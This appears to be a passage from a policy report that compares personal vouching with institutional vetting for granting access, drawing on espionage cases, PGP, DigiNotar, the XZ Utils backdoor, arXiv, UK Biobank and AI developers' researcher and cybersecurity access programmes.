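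The Air Force's inspector general examined the airman's unit as well as the airman. *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks* (Benjamin, 2023) reports that two of the main causes were that unit members deliberately failed to report concerns and that the unit was careless with classified information. Some members knew of as many as four incidents, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*. A smaller number knew more about how he was seeking out intelligence and withheld details because they feared how security officials would react. Task & Purpose reported that three people who understood their duty to report him intentionally did not, and that the Air Force disciplined 15 people, from staff sergeant to colonel.

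Teixeira had a clearance and his unit had written rules, but this formal vetting did not prevent him from leaking classified documents. Personal familiarity also failed, as it had at the Bangor submarine base, although Teixeira's colleagues, unlike those at Bangor, were required by the rules to report concerns.

The inspector general found no evidence that the airman's supervisors knew about the leaks themselves, Stars and Stripes (2023) reported. They had seen him looking at intelligence he didn't need, but could have put that down to curiosity. Reporting him might have ended his career over what seemed a minor fault. Friends of a student in a laboratory would be similarly reluctant to report that the student kept asking an AI model about matters outside the approved project. A developer could have someone outside the laboratory review unusual use rather than depend on the student's friends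 to report it.

Such silence is common but may not be typical. Jaros and colleagues found that somebody had noticed worrying behaviour in 32 of their 83 cases, and somebody reported it in 23 of those. That is a better record than Teixeira's unit had. However, journalists and courts are more likely to learn about a worry if someone reported it, so the data probably include too few cases in which everybody kept quiet. The study also doesn't show how many reports came early enough to prevent harm.

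### From periodic checks to continuous vetting

For decades, the US government reinvestigated people with a Top Secret clearance about every five years and people with a Secret clearance about every ten. Under continuous vetting, computers check criminal, financial and other records for as long as someone holds a clearance, and staff follow up on anything that looks serious. The Defense Department said in October 2021 that it had enrolled all its cleared personnel, about 3.6 million people.

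The five years between reinvestigations for a Top Secret clearance is longer than many espionage careers. Jaros and colleagues could date the careers of 79 offenders, and 32 of those lasted two years or less. If someone with this clearance starts spying at a random point between two reinvestigations and continues for two years, there is a 60 per cent chance that no reinvestigation takes place in that time. With ten years between checks, the chance is 80 per cent.

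More frequent checks help only if the problem leaves a record. Before their arrest, 25 of the 83 offenders had done something covered by the government's guideline on criminal conduct, and 21 had done something covered by the one on finances. Depending on how far these groups overlap, between 25 and 46 people, or 30 to 55 per cent, had at least one of the two kinds of problem. An automatic check might have caught even fewer than 25, since a crime or an unpaid debt doesn't always reach a database. Nearly all the offenders had broken rules on handling protected information, but such violations are more likely to appear in an employer's computer logs than in court records. Teixeira was leaking documents after the Defense Department had finished enrolling its staff, and his colleagues noticed behaviour that no bank or court would record.

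The main objection to continuous vetting is that it makes errors. A database may confuse two people with the same name, or record an arrest and omit the acquittal. Factual errors had already led to wrong refusals in the select agent programme. If one cleared person in 1,000 were wrongly flagged each year, the Defense Department would have 3,600 false alerts to sort out. A careful investigator can resolve most of them quickly, but only if the person hears about the alert and can respond. A high number of alerts therefore doesn't show that continuous vetting works. One would also have to know how many were correct, and how many of those concerned someone likely to do harm.

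AI developers could use a much simpler version to find approvals that are out of date because someone changed jobs. A university could notify the developer the day a researcher leaves. This would reveal Marten's departure from her college, but not a decision to sell her results while she was still there.

### Cases at AI companies

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said that from May 2022 he copied thousands of pages of confidential material about the chips and software in Google's AI computing centres, while secretly working with two technology companies in China. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven counts of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government.

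The Google employee's first theft came about three years after he was hired, which is consistent with an approval that had gone out of date. His outside work also meant that Google would have needed new information about him. But the jury did not have to decide what he intended in 2019, so the verdict can't show whether a better check at hiring would have stopped him.

An OpenAI engineer has been accused of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco, but no court has found that he did. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff found the recorder on 30 September 2026 and that the FBI arrested the engineer on 9 October. The criminal complaint says he joined the company in July 2025 and had no authority to enter the room. Officials believe the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's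 technology, according to *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (ABC News, 2026). *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the company saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. In November, the Chinese news outlet Ifeng reported that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

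If the allegations are true, the engineer used his access to the building to reach a room he was not supposed to enter. That would be a failure to control where employees can go, and only weak evidence of how OpenAI chooses people to use its models. It would still be unclear whether he had planned this before he joined.

### What collections of cases leave out

All these collections include only offenders who were found. Of the 83 people in the study by Jaros and colleagues, 28 had at some point dealt with an undercover agent or informant, and 21 had told someone outside the scheme what they were doing. A spy who did neither is harder to catch and so less likely to be in the data. The finding that a quarter of offenders talked may therefore overstate how well placed colleagues are to detect spies.

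The total also depends on who counts as a spy and on prosecutors' choices. Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, used broader criteria and identified 1,485 spies for the years 1990 to 2019, while Herbig's database held 67 American citizens who began between 1990 and 2015. Wood and Wiskoff (1992), in *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II*, thought that changes in prosecution policy might explain part of an earlier rise in known cases. In Herbig's data, the share of offenders without a clearance rose from 18 per cent among those who began before 1980 to 43 per cent among those who began after 1989, partly because the government increasingly prosecuted other offences, such as breaking export controls, alongside classic spying. The rise therefore does not prove that clearances had become better at keeping spies out.

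Few of the studies compare offenders with similar people who did nothing wrong. Fischer tries to in *Espionage by the Numbers*, reporting that 39 per cent of arrested spies had foreign relatives and that this was substantially more than among cleared staff in general, but gives no figure for the staff. Suppose that 13 per cent of cleared staff had foreign relatives and that one in 10,000 was a spy. Three in 10,000 of those with foreign relatives would then be spies, so refusing clearance to all of them would turn away 9,997 loyal people for every three spies. In most of the cases, the relative had also played no part in the recruitment.

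Biosecurity has the same shortage of evidence. In *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, Zhang (2026) reviewed policy on research that others could misuse. Zhang classed the advice on insider threats as relying mainly on evidence from neighbouring fields, case studies and emerging policy analysis, and warned that insider screening could become discriminatory.

Nearly all the cases come from organizations that vet, which is the most serious limit on using them to compare personal trust with institutional vetting. Suppose an institution approves 3 million people and one in 100,000 betrays it, while a personal network approves 1,000 people and one in 500 betrays it. A researcher who found every case would have 30 from the institution and two from the network. Vetted people would make up 94 per cent of the collection, although the network's failure rate was 200 times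 higher. If the network were instead ten times safer than the institution, it would probably have no cases at all, and the collection would look much the same. The espionage records therefore can't show whether personal trust does better or worse. To find out, researchers would need to know how many people each approach had approved and look equally hard for misuse in both.

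## What happened when other communities grew

Nobody has run that comparison, but several communities outside AI have had to change how they admit people as they grew, and records of those changes exist. These communities include PGP users, who certify one another's encryption keys; volunteers who maintain free software that companies everywhere depend on; scientists who post papers on arXiv before journals have reviewed them; and medical researchers who apply for data from UK Biobank, a British health study. The damage a bad newcomer can do varies widely among them. A worthless paper mostly wastes readers' time, while a hidden flaw in common software could open millions of computers to an attacker. The records are therefore better evidence of how each way of granting access fails than of which fails more often.

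### Signing one another's keys

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP in 1991 so that ordinary people could encrypt their email. Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key, which they need to read it. It is hard to know who a public key belongs to. If an impostor publishes a key under a journalist's name, sources who use it will encrypt their messages for the impostor instead of the journalist.

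PGP users confirmed who owned a key by vouching for one another. Two people met, checked each other's passports and signed each other's keys. Someone who had checked Bob's key and trusted him to be careful could then accept a stranger's key that Bob had signed. GnuPG, a free program that works the same way, by default accepts a key with one signature from a person the user trusts fully, or three from people the user trusts somewhat, and it follows chains of up to five steps. Every user decides whose signatures to rely on, so there is no central office whose mistake would affect everyone. A signature confirms only who owns a key, not whether that person is honest.

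Ulrich, Holz and colleagues (2011) measured how far this network reached in *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust*. They analysed a copy of the public key servers from the end of 2009, which held about 2.7 million keys. Only about 325,000 of these had a signature connecting them to someone else's key. The largest group in which a chain of signatures led from every key to every other had about 45,000 keys, or 1.7 per cent of all keys and 14 per cent of connected ones. The first percentage understates the network's reach, because the servers kept keys that people had abandoned. But even among people with connected keys, two strangers usually had no chain of signatures running in both directions between them.

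Most users were also unwilling or unable to do the work that vouching required. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) gave 12 people 90 minutes to send encrypted messages with PGP. Four signed and encrypted a message correctly, and three accidentally sent the secret message unencrypted. The experiment tested the whole program, so it doesn't show how much of the trouble came from having to judge other people's keys.

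Anyone could attach a signature to anyone else's key on the public servers, and in 2019 attackers attached tens of thousands to the keys of two well-known developers. Programs that downloaded those keys slowed down or stopped working. The developers of GnuPG responded by making it ignore, by default, other people's signatures on keys it fetches from a server. Most users therefore lost the vouching system unless they took steps to keep it.

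The Python Package Index, the main public library of programs written in Python, stopped supporting PGP signatures in May 2023. Its staff had looked at the 1,069 keys used to sign programs over the previous three years. They couldn't find about 30 per cent of them on the major key servers, and they couldn't properly verify nearly half of the rest. The library now encourages authors to prove who they are through an account at a company such as GitHub, which hosts software projects. The messaging apps Signal and WhatsApp also rely on a central institution, handing out keys from their own servers. Users can compare a code in person to check the keys, but they don't have to.

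Personal vouching survives in small groups with a common purpose. Debian, a free operating system with roughly 1,000 developers, normally expects a newcomer to get an existing developer to sign their cryptographic key. But it also keeps a membership list and puts applicants through a written procedure, so the signature is one piece of evidence among several.

### One company that could vouch for any website

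Online shops couldn't have grown by relying on key-signing, since few customers ever meet a shop's owner. Web browsers come with a list of certificate authorities, organizations that confirm that whoever runs a website controls its address. The authority issues a digital certificate and the browser checks it, so the visitor doesn't need to know anyone involved. One authority, the nonprofit Let's Encrypt, issues certificates automatically and free of charge to hundreds of millions of websites, a scale no network of acquaintances has approached.

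The system was weak because any authority on the list could vouch for any website in the world. DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for the Dutch government and others, had passed its formal audits. A hacker broke into its network in the summer of 2011, and IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reports traces of the attack from as early as 17 June. The hacker issued the first false certificate on 10 July and compromised all the company's certificate servers, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*. Investigators eventually found 531 false certificates.

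One of these covered Google's websites. Somebody used it to intercept connections between Google and users in Iran, whose browsers showed a secure connection while the attacker could read their traffic and collect their passwords. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated the breach, estimated that the attack affected about 300,000 users over several weeks, almost all of them in Iran. The estimate is based on a count of 298,140 internet addresses, so it is inexact, because people can share an address or use several.

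At the end of July, DigiNotar believed it had contained the intrusion. The public learned otherwise on 28 August, after an Iranian using Google's Chrome browser saw a warning. Chrome happened to contain a separate list of the authorities allowed to vouch for Google's own sites, and DigiNotar wasn't on it. Few of the people exposed had probably heard of DigiNotar, let alone chosen to trust it.

De Tomas Colatin's *DigiNotar (2011)* explains that browser makers had to reject every certificate DigiNotar had ever issued, because nobody could identify all the false ones. The rejected certificates included genuine ones that Dutch public services relied on. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September. If each certificate is seen as an approval for access, the browser makers could stop the bad approvals only by withdrawing thousands of good ones as well.

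That is even harder with a larger authority. When Google lost confidence in certificates from Symantec, one of the biggest issuers, it announced a plan in 2017 to stop trusting them and took until October 2018 to carry it out, to give websites time to replace them. Since 2018, Chrome has also required authorities to enter new certificates in public logs, which website owners can search for certificates that nobody requested. The logs don't prevent bad approvals, but they let people outside the authority find them.

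### Two years of useful work

XZ Utils is a free program for compressing files, and almost every computer that runs the Linux operating system includes it. For years a single volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the maintenance. Open-source projects like this publish their code, and anyone may suggest a change, but only a maintainer can approve one. People usually become maintainers by making good suggestions for long enough that the existing maintainers trust them.

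In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a first small improvement, according to a timeline published by the programmer Russ Cox. More useful improvements followed. In the spring of 2022, other strangers began to complain on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should bring in another maintainer. Collin answered that he was in poor health and that the project was an unpaid hobby. By early 2023, Jia Tan could approve changes. In February 2024, Jia Tan, now a maintainer, released a version of the software with a hidden way into computers that used it.

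Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it by accident while investigating why logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should. He published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then, the altered program had reached mainly test versions of the big Linux systems. No one is known to have used it to break in. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether more than one person used the name.

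Reputation can't deter an attacker this patient. The contributions worked as a costly signal of the kind Leeson described. Two years of honest programming is a lot of work for a criminal who wants one company's data, but not for anyone who wants secret access to a large share of the world's servers.

Collin hardly knew Jia Tan beyond exchanging messages about code, so his decision also doesn't show that acquaintance is worthless. A friend who had met Jia Tan's family and former employers would have had more evidence, although a professional agent might have supplied people to play those roles too. The complaints on the mailing list worked like false references and put pressure on Collin, who had no colleague to consult. Dixit's prediction that groups do worst at an intermediate size fits the situation quite well. Millions of machines depended on XZ Utils, which had too many users for them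 to know who maintained it, and none of those users was paying for anyone to check.

Similar approaches turned up elsewhere within weeks. In April 2024, the OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used web software, reported that strangers had emailed urging it to make them maintainers of a project they had done little work on, which it refused to do.

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, published a set of security rules for projects in February 2025. At the strictest level, a project must have a written policy of reviewing people before they get powers such as approving changes, and someone other than the author must approve each change. The foundation recommends that the review confirm the person's identity, for example through their connection with a known organization. That would have made it harder for Jia Tan to gain such powers, but it would also make it harder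 for the many honest volunteers who work alone or under a pseudonym. The rules are voluntary, and a project with one tired maintainer has nobody to do the reviews.

The large software platforms have concentrated on preventing account theft. GitHub and the Python Package Index now require many or all authors to confirm a login with a second device. This is a sensible defence, since thieves have taken over many maintainers' accounts, but Jia Tan would have passed every such check because the account was Jia Tan's own.

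In one of the best-known open-source projects, formal rules came from outside. In October 2024, the managers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, removed about a dozen maintainers with apparent links to Russia, citing legal compliance. They said the maintainers could return if they supplied suitable documents. Some had contributed for years, and nobody accused them of harming the code. If they were as honest as they seemed, the rule wrongly excluded them and took no account of their record.

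Other projects have gone back to vouching. In February 2026 the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a tool that lets projects reject contributions from anyone an existing member hasn't approved. The reason was the flood of poor code that strangers can now produce with AI, more than the fear of spies. Maintainers can no longer assume that a good-looking contribution took effort.

### arXiv's return to personal endorsement

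The same loss of evidence has changed the rules at arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review. When arXiv began in 1991, it received about ten papers a month. Physics Today reported that it now hosts nearly 3 million papers and receives roughly 24,000 a month. That number is rising, partly because of papers written by AI.

Since 2004, arXiv has required newcomers to have an endorsement before posting in a field. They could get one by asking an established author, but arXiv endorsed many people automatically because they had an email address at a recognized university or laboratory. For most academics, institutional affiliation therefore served as the endorsement, without the institution's knowledge.

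On 21 January 2026 arXiv stopped accepting an institutional email address as sufficient for first-time submitters. They now need an endorsement from an established author in their field, according to a news report reposted by Library Learning Space (2026), while people who have already posted in that field need none. Ralph Wijers, the astronomer who chairs arXiv's editorial council, attributed the change to a rise in fraudulent submissions. Universities give every student an address, so having one is no evidence that someone can write a physics paper. An established author can at least tell whether the applicant knows the basic facts of the subject.

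arXiv is a counterexample to the idea that growing communities always replace personal recommendations with institutional credentials. It used institutional credentials for two decades, at a scale no group of friends could manage, and then gave personal judgement more weight.

It did so within a formal procedure, however. arXiv requires endorsers to have written a certain number of papers in the field between three months and five years ago. It records endorsements and refusals, and can suspend an endorser or revoke an endorsement. Moderators can still reject a paper after an endorsement. The arrangement resembles Dixit's two-tier model more than a private club, because thousands of authors supply local knowledge and a central body keeps the records.

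An endorser does not need to know the applicant, either. The endorser only has to check that the paper suits the field, so the rule is easier for outsiders to meet than it sounds. If Ilse Marten had never posted on arXiv, her college address would probably have been enough under the old rule, but under the new one she would need an endorser. She could send her paper to an author she cites, who would need perhaps half an hour to decide. An AI company employee who gave her a helpful-only model would be taking a much larger risk on a stranger.

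In an *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher describes telling arXiv's support staff that the endorsement rule disadvantages people outside institutions. After the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, arXiv replied that it could make no exceptions. The letter shows how a request for personal endorsement can become a rigid rule for someone who has nobody to ask, though it gives only one side of one dispute and doesn't establish that the researcher's paper was good.

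Endorsement also applies only when an author is new to a field, so an established scientist can start submitting careless machine-written papers without anyone having to vouch for them again. By July 2026, arXiv had a central penalty for this. CERN Courier (2026) reported that authors risk a year's suspension if a paper contains unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, set the standard of proof at "incontrovertible evidence". arXiv therefore strengthened both personal endorsement and institutional enforcement within the same year. It has not published figures on how many fraudulent papers either measure has stopped, or how many good ones never appeared.

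### UK Biobank's approved researchers

UK Biobank had institutional vetting from the start. It recruited half a million British volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and collected their blood, health records and, later, complete genetic sequences. Since 2012, researchers anywhere in the world have been able to apply for the data, which does not include the volunteers' names.

According to a report published in June (UK Biobank, 2026), an institution has to show a record of genuine health research and must not be in a country under British, American or EU sanctions. Staff assess the project and check the background of each researcher, who must belong to a recognized organization. The institution then signs a contract not to pass the data on and to delete them when the project ends, usually after three years. It also files an annual report confirming, among other things, that everyone with access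 is registered. These conditions are at least as strict as those of most academic AI access schemes.

UK Biobank's scheme grew very large, with 28,582 researchers on its mailing list in April 2026. Until 2024 most of them could download data to their own computers, because such studies normally shared data that way in 2012. About 1,500 institutions had permission to download the data.

Most of the known exposures have been accidents. Scientific journals often ask researchers to publish the code behind their results, and some researchers uploaded participants' data along with it. UK Biobank had to send GitHub at least 80 legal takedown notices, according to Rocher and Morley in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*. One file contained hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 participants. UK Biobank emphasized that the data contained no names and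 that it knew of no one an outsider had identified against their will. Rocher and Morley answered that a person's combination of ordinary facts is often unique, and that the *Guardian* newspaper had identified one participant from two easily known facts. UK Biobank points out that this participant was cooperating with the newspaper, so the test shows that identification is possible but not how often a stranger would succeed.

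In 2024, UK Biobank began moving research onto its own online platform, where researchers could analyse the data but were no longer supposed to download them. This is structured access in Shevlane's sense. Researchers still needed to download their results, though, and nobody checked whether a file labelled as results contained results.

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that somebody was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank. Most offered help with analysis or figures that were already public, but three appeared to offer data on individual participants. Alibaba, which owns the site, removed them. UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data.

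In two of the three cases, the lead researcher at a Chinese hospital said that the seller was not on the project. One seller was a postgraduate and the other a temporary employee, and each had gained access through a registered researcher's account. In the third case, investigators traced a screenshot in the listing to one project and a data set to another, and could not explain why the two differed. UK Biobank acknowledged that it relied heavily on what the institutions told it and couldn't verify this independently.

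If those accounts are right, the two explained cases were onward sharing. Stricter vetting of applicants would not have stopped either seller, because neither had applied. It is less clear what the registered colleagues did wrong, since one person can use another's account with or without permission. The three listings amount to about one for every 9,500 researchers on the mailing list. This rate counts only known cases, and UK Biobank learned of these from an outsider after its own monitoring had missed all three.

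Because each project received its own set of participant codes, UK Biobank could trace a screenshot on a shopping site to a particular hospital. It banned the hospitals concerned. A personal network that had passed the data from friend to friend would have had no such way to trace a leak. But UK Biobank could not control copies it had already distributed. About 700 institutions whose contracts had expired had not confirmed that they had deleted their data, though some had probably deleted it and neglected the paperwork.

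### The closure of the platform

On 23 April, at the government's request, UK Biobank shut the platform to everybody. Analyses stopped mid-run. Students wrote in about thesis deadlines, and companies wrote in about projects they had paid for. The notice to researchers gave early May as the expected date for access to return.

In the summer, UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, told researchers to expect its platform to reopen gradually from September (Collins 2026, *UKB-RAP*). At first they would be able to work on the platform but not export results. Staff would later check a limited number of files by hand, until an automatic system took over in early 2027. UK Biobank had estimated that manual checks at its full scale would need more than 80 full-time staff.

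The platform had still not reopened by the end of September. On 22 October, Collins announced that an outside security company had found it satisfactory and that UK Biobank was waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that supply health records, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). By then the platform had been closed for six months. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited local researchers to a meeting on 16 December about a "staged reopening". UK Biobank had also stopped taking applications for new projects.

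By closing access in response to three listings, UK Biobank temporarily and wrongly refused many thousands of researchers, though some people on the mailing list had finished their research and others could keep working on copies they had downloaded earlier. The closure may still have been right, because health data can't be recalled once somebody has sold them and the study depends on the goodwill of its volunteers. By 22 May, 158 of the about 425,000 volunteers UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing because of the incident, or fewer than one in 2,500.

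The new rules put less weight on who a researcher is. Access now depends on completed training, up-to-date annual reports and confirmed deletion of data from finished projects. Researchers who post participants' data publicly face sanctions. An expert asked by the Science Media Centre about the June report thought the most important change was to stop data on individuals from leaving the platform, because the old weakness "was built on trust". Inoue (2026), commenting on the case in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, likewise argued that a review before access isn't enough and that institutions need to remain accountable for what happens to the data afterwards. In July, the British government published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), which gives guidance on how approved users should access genetic data in general.

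### Local and system-wide failure

| System | Size | Who lets newcomers in | Known failures | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGP | 2.7 million keys in 2009, 45,000 of them mutually connected | Other users, who sign keys | Flood of unwanted signatures in 2019 | Software ignores most signatures by default |
| Web certificates | Hundreds of millions of websites | Authorities on the browsers' list | DigiNotar, with about 300,000 users exposed | DigiNotar removed, public logs of certificates |
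| XZ Utils | One main maintainer, millions of machines | The existing maintainer | Hidden way in, found in 2024 | Voluntary rules for reviewing maintainers in other projects |
| arXiv | About 24,000 papers a month | An established author, under central rules | Fraudulent and careless AI-written papers | Institutional address no longer enough, one-year suspensions |
| UK Biobank | 28,582 researchers | Staff and a committee | Accidental uploads, three sale listings | Platform closed for months, checks on downloads |

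Failures in personal networks seem more likely to stay local, while a central authority can fail for everyone at once. A PGP user who carelessly signs an impostor's key misleads only the people who rely on that user's signature, and a careless arXiv endorser lets in one author. DigiNotar's failure exposed people on another continent, and UK Biobank's closure stopped work in some 60 countries. The evidence that personal networks fail locally is thin, however, because small failures seldom make the news, and nobody knows, for example, how many people have accepted a false PGP key.

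Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people want access, and they either form 100 circles of 100, each with its own gatekeeper, or all depend on one central office. Each gatekeeper, including the central office, independently has a 1 per cent chance of failing badly in any year. Under both arrangements, an average of 100 people a year are affected. With the circles, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure in any year, but the failures in that year would usually affect only 100 or 200 people. The central office would fail only once in 100 years on average, but its failure would affect all 10,000 people.

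The web's certificate system combined the drawbacks of both. It had many gatekeepers, any of which might fail, and each could approve a website for the whole world. In the example, that would mean a 63 per cent chance every year that all 10,000 people were exposed. XZ Utils had a similar flaw without any central authority. One man personally decided to trust a contributor, and that decision could have affected most of the internet because so much other software included his. A gatekeeper's failure can affect everyone who relies on its decisions, so a personal network limits the damage only if each circle relies on its own gatekeeper.

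A hundred separate circles may be a safer way to grant access to AI models than one central office, as long as the developer can close a bad user's account, because the central office's failure or closure would affect every researcher. If approved people receive the weights, a failure in one circle can't be contained. The main concern would then be the 63 per cent chance that some gatekeeper fails, so a developer would want as few gatekeepers as possible.

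## How AI developers choose who gets access

Each AI developer decides centrally who gets access to its own models. OpenAI and Anthropic separately choose which outsiders get free credits, versions that refuse fewer requests, or models not on general sale. The table compares seven of their programmes.

| Programme | Open to | What it gives | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI researcher access | Researchers at universities, other research organizations and nonprofits | Up to $1,000 of credits for public models | 12 months |
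| OpenAI early safety testing | Safety researchers who applied by 10 January 2025 | Models before release | Not stated |
| OpenAI life science access | Selected institutions with a service agreement | Fewer refusals on sensitive biology | Not stated |
| OpenAI Trusted Access for Cyber | Adults, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on security work, special models for some | No fixed term |
| Anthropic external researcher access | Outside researchers, mainly on AI safety | Credits | Not stated, new application needed |
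| Anthropic life sciences verification | Eligible life science organizations | Specialized access | One year, or about six months if high-risk |
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing | Organizations Anthropic selected | A model unusually good at finding software flaws | Not stated |

The company decides who gets access in all seven cases. The more its model could help an attacker, the more the company tends to rely on organizations it already knows.

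### Credits for researchers

The least risky programmes mostly provide funding rather than special access. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program* offers credits only for models that anyone can buy. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must hold an active post at a university or other research organization, or work for a nonprofit. On the form, they give their research question and explain how they plan to use the models. OpenAI reviews applications every three months and may take another four weeks to issue credits, so someone who just misses a round could wait about four months.

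Ilse Marten would qualify because she teaches at a college, and OpenAI particularly encourages people with little funding to apply. But the credits would not get her the version with fewer refusals that her project needs. If OpenAI turned her down, she could pay for the same models herself, and a criminal chosen by mistake would gain only $1,000 worth of access to models already on sale. Simple criteria are therefore good enough for awarding these credits, though they wrongly exclude some people, mainly capable researchers without an institution.

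Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program also awards credits tied to a project, and researchers who want more must apply again, according to the terms Adan and colleagues read in December 2025.

OpenAI combines selection with personal invitation in a larger scheme for academics. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that each academic OpenAI selects can invite four collaborators from the same institution. If every selected academic used all four invitations, four in five users would have got in through a colleague. Few personal networks have reached this scale of vouching, and OpenAI can allow it because these people use models with the ordinary safeguards.

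### Early models and sensitive biology

In December 2024 OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its next models. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* describes the projects it wanted, such as new tests of dangerous abilities and controlled demonstrations of how a model could cause serious harm. It gives much less detail about how OpenAI would choose between applicants. OpenAI already worked with government institutes, outside testing organizations and its own network of testers, and the call gave researchers outside these groups a way to apply. Applications were open for a few weeks and had closed by February 2025.

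OpenAI limits its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to selected institutions that have a service agreement with the company. It considers each institution's biosafety and security controls and what it wants to do. OpenAI's models give approved institutions more detailed answers about work that could help either to cure diseases or to spread them, but still refuse to help with weapons. Institutions request the application form from their OpenAI account representative.

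A service agreement has some value as evidence because OpenAI knows which organization it is dealing with and can enforce the contract. The select agent programme similarly requires a laboratory to register before its scientists can handle anthrax. But a laboratory doesn't have to be a government customer to apply for registration, whereas it needs an account representative at OpenAI to request OpenAI's form.

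Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program grants approval for a limited time, which is shorter where the risk is higher. By Lavinda's reading of the terms, standard approval lasts 365 days and high-risk approval about 182. If an approved scientist changes jobs at a random point in the term and Anthropic notices only at renewal, the outdated approval remains in place for an average of six months under the standard term and three months under the shorter one.

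### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme has changed more than any of the others. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced it in February as a pilot with two routes. Individuals who proved their identity through an automated check would get fewer refusals when they worked on security. People who wanted still more permissive models could express interest in an "invite-only program".

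In April OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and it added tiers. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the change as a shift from restricting what models can do towards checking who uses them. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promised clear, objective criteria and more automatic decisions, and said it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It also reserved the new GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests, for vetted security companies, organizations and researchers.

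Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participating organizations. Eight were large financial firms, such as Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, and OpenAI called the participants "already world-renowned". Reputation is reasonable to consider for a bank that protects millions of accounts, but hard to turn into a criterion that an unknown applicant can meet. OpenAI also gave credits to smaller security firms, including Trail of Bits and Semgrep.

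In May, OpenAI kept the same division in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Most approved users got GPT‑5.5 with fewer refusals, and a smaller set of partners got GPT‑5.5‑Cyber. In August, OpenAI named the two tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

The difference between them is large. OpenAI gave its models a set of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the models completed these shares of the requests:

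| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue hardly changes how the model responds to requests of this kind. But it also removes filters that block more ordinary defensive work, such as analyzing malware or checking that a patch works, which this test didn't measure. The figures suggest that mistakenly giving an attacker Blue access would help them little with the most advanced work, while giving them Red access could help a great deal.

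### What an individual has to do

Since the autumn of 2026, an individual who wants Blue has needed a paid plan, extra account security and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. OpenAI then verifies the applicant's identity and refuses anyone under 18. The programme doesn't operate in every region.

An applicant who fails verification can try again if the system offers another attempt. Support staff can't overturn the result or explain the checks behind it. An earlier reply in OpenAI's forum ruled out both retries and appeals. It appeared in the thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, whose title refers to Persona, a company that checks identity documents.

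Approval has no fixed end date, but OpenAI withdraws it if the person gives up the security key or the paid plan. To get it back, the person has to go through the review again and may be rejected. OpenAI has also withdrawn approvals because of its own technical error.

Individual approval does well on only one of the four tests of institutional vetting. OpenAI publishes the basic requirements, though not everything it checks. It doesn't give refused applicants a useful reason, set a date for renewal or offer an appeal to someone else. The security key makes an account harder to steal or lend, but it doesn't show whether the owner has left security work or started selling stolen data.

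Companies go through a different review. In its enterprise form, titled *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請* in Japanese, OpenAI asks for further identity checks and a description of the work, and acknowledges that these measures won't prevent all misuse. Part of the form concerns the applicant's relationship with OpenAI, which may mean only whether the company is already a customer. Once OpenAI approves a company, the company's administrators choose which employees or projects get access, but they are not allowed to give it to customers or other outsiders.

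This resembles Dixit's two-tier arrangement, because an administrator knows who works on what and can remove people who leave. It also makes OpenAI depend on administrators it may never have met. In June, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* required companies to reserve a whole account for internal security work. By late November, a company could keep one account and switch on access for particular employees and internal projects. The newer rule takes less effort to follow, but a careless administrator could more easily include the wrong project.

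### Invitation at the top

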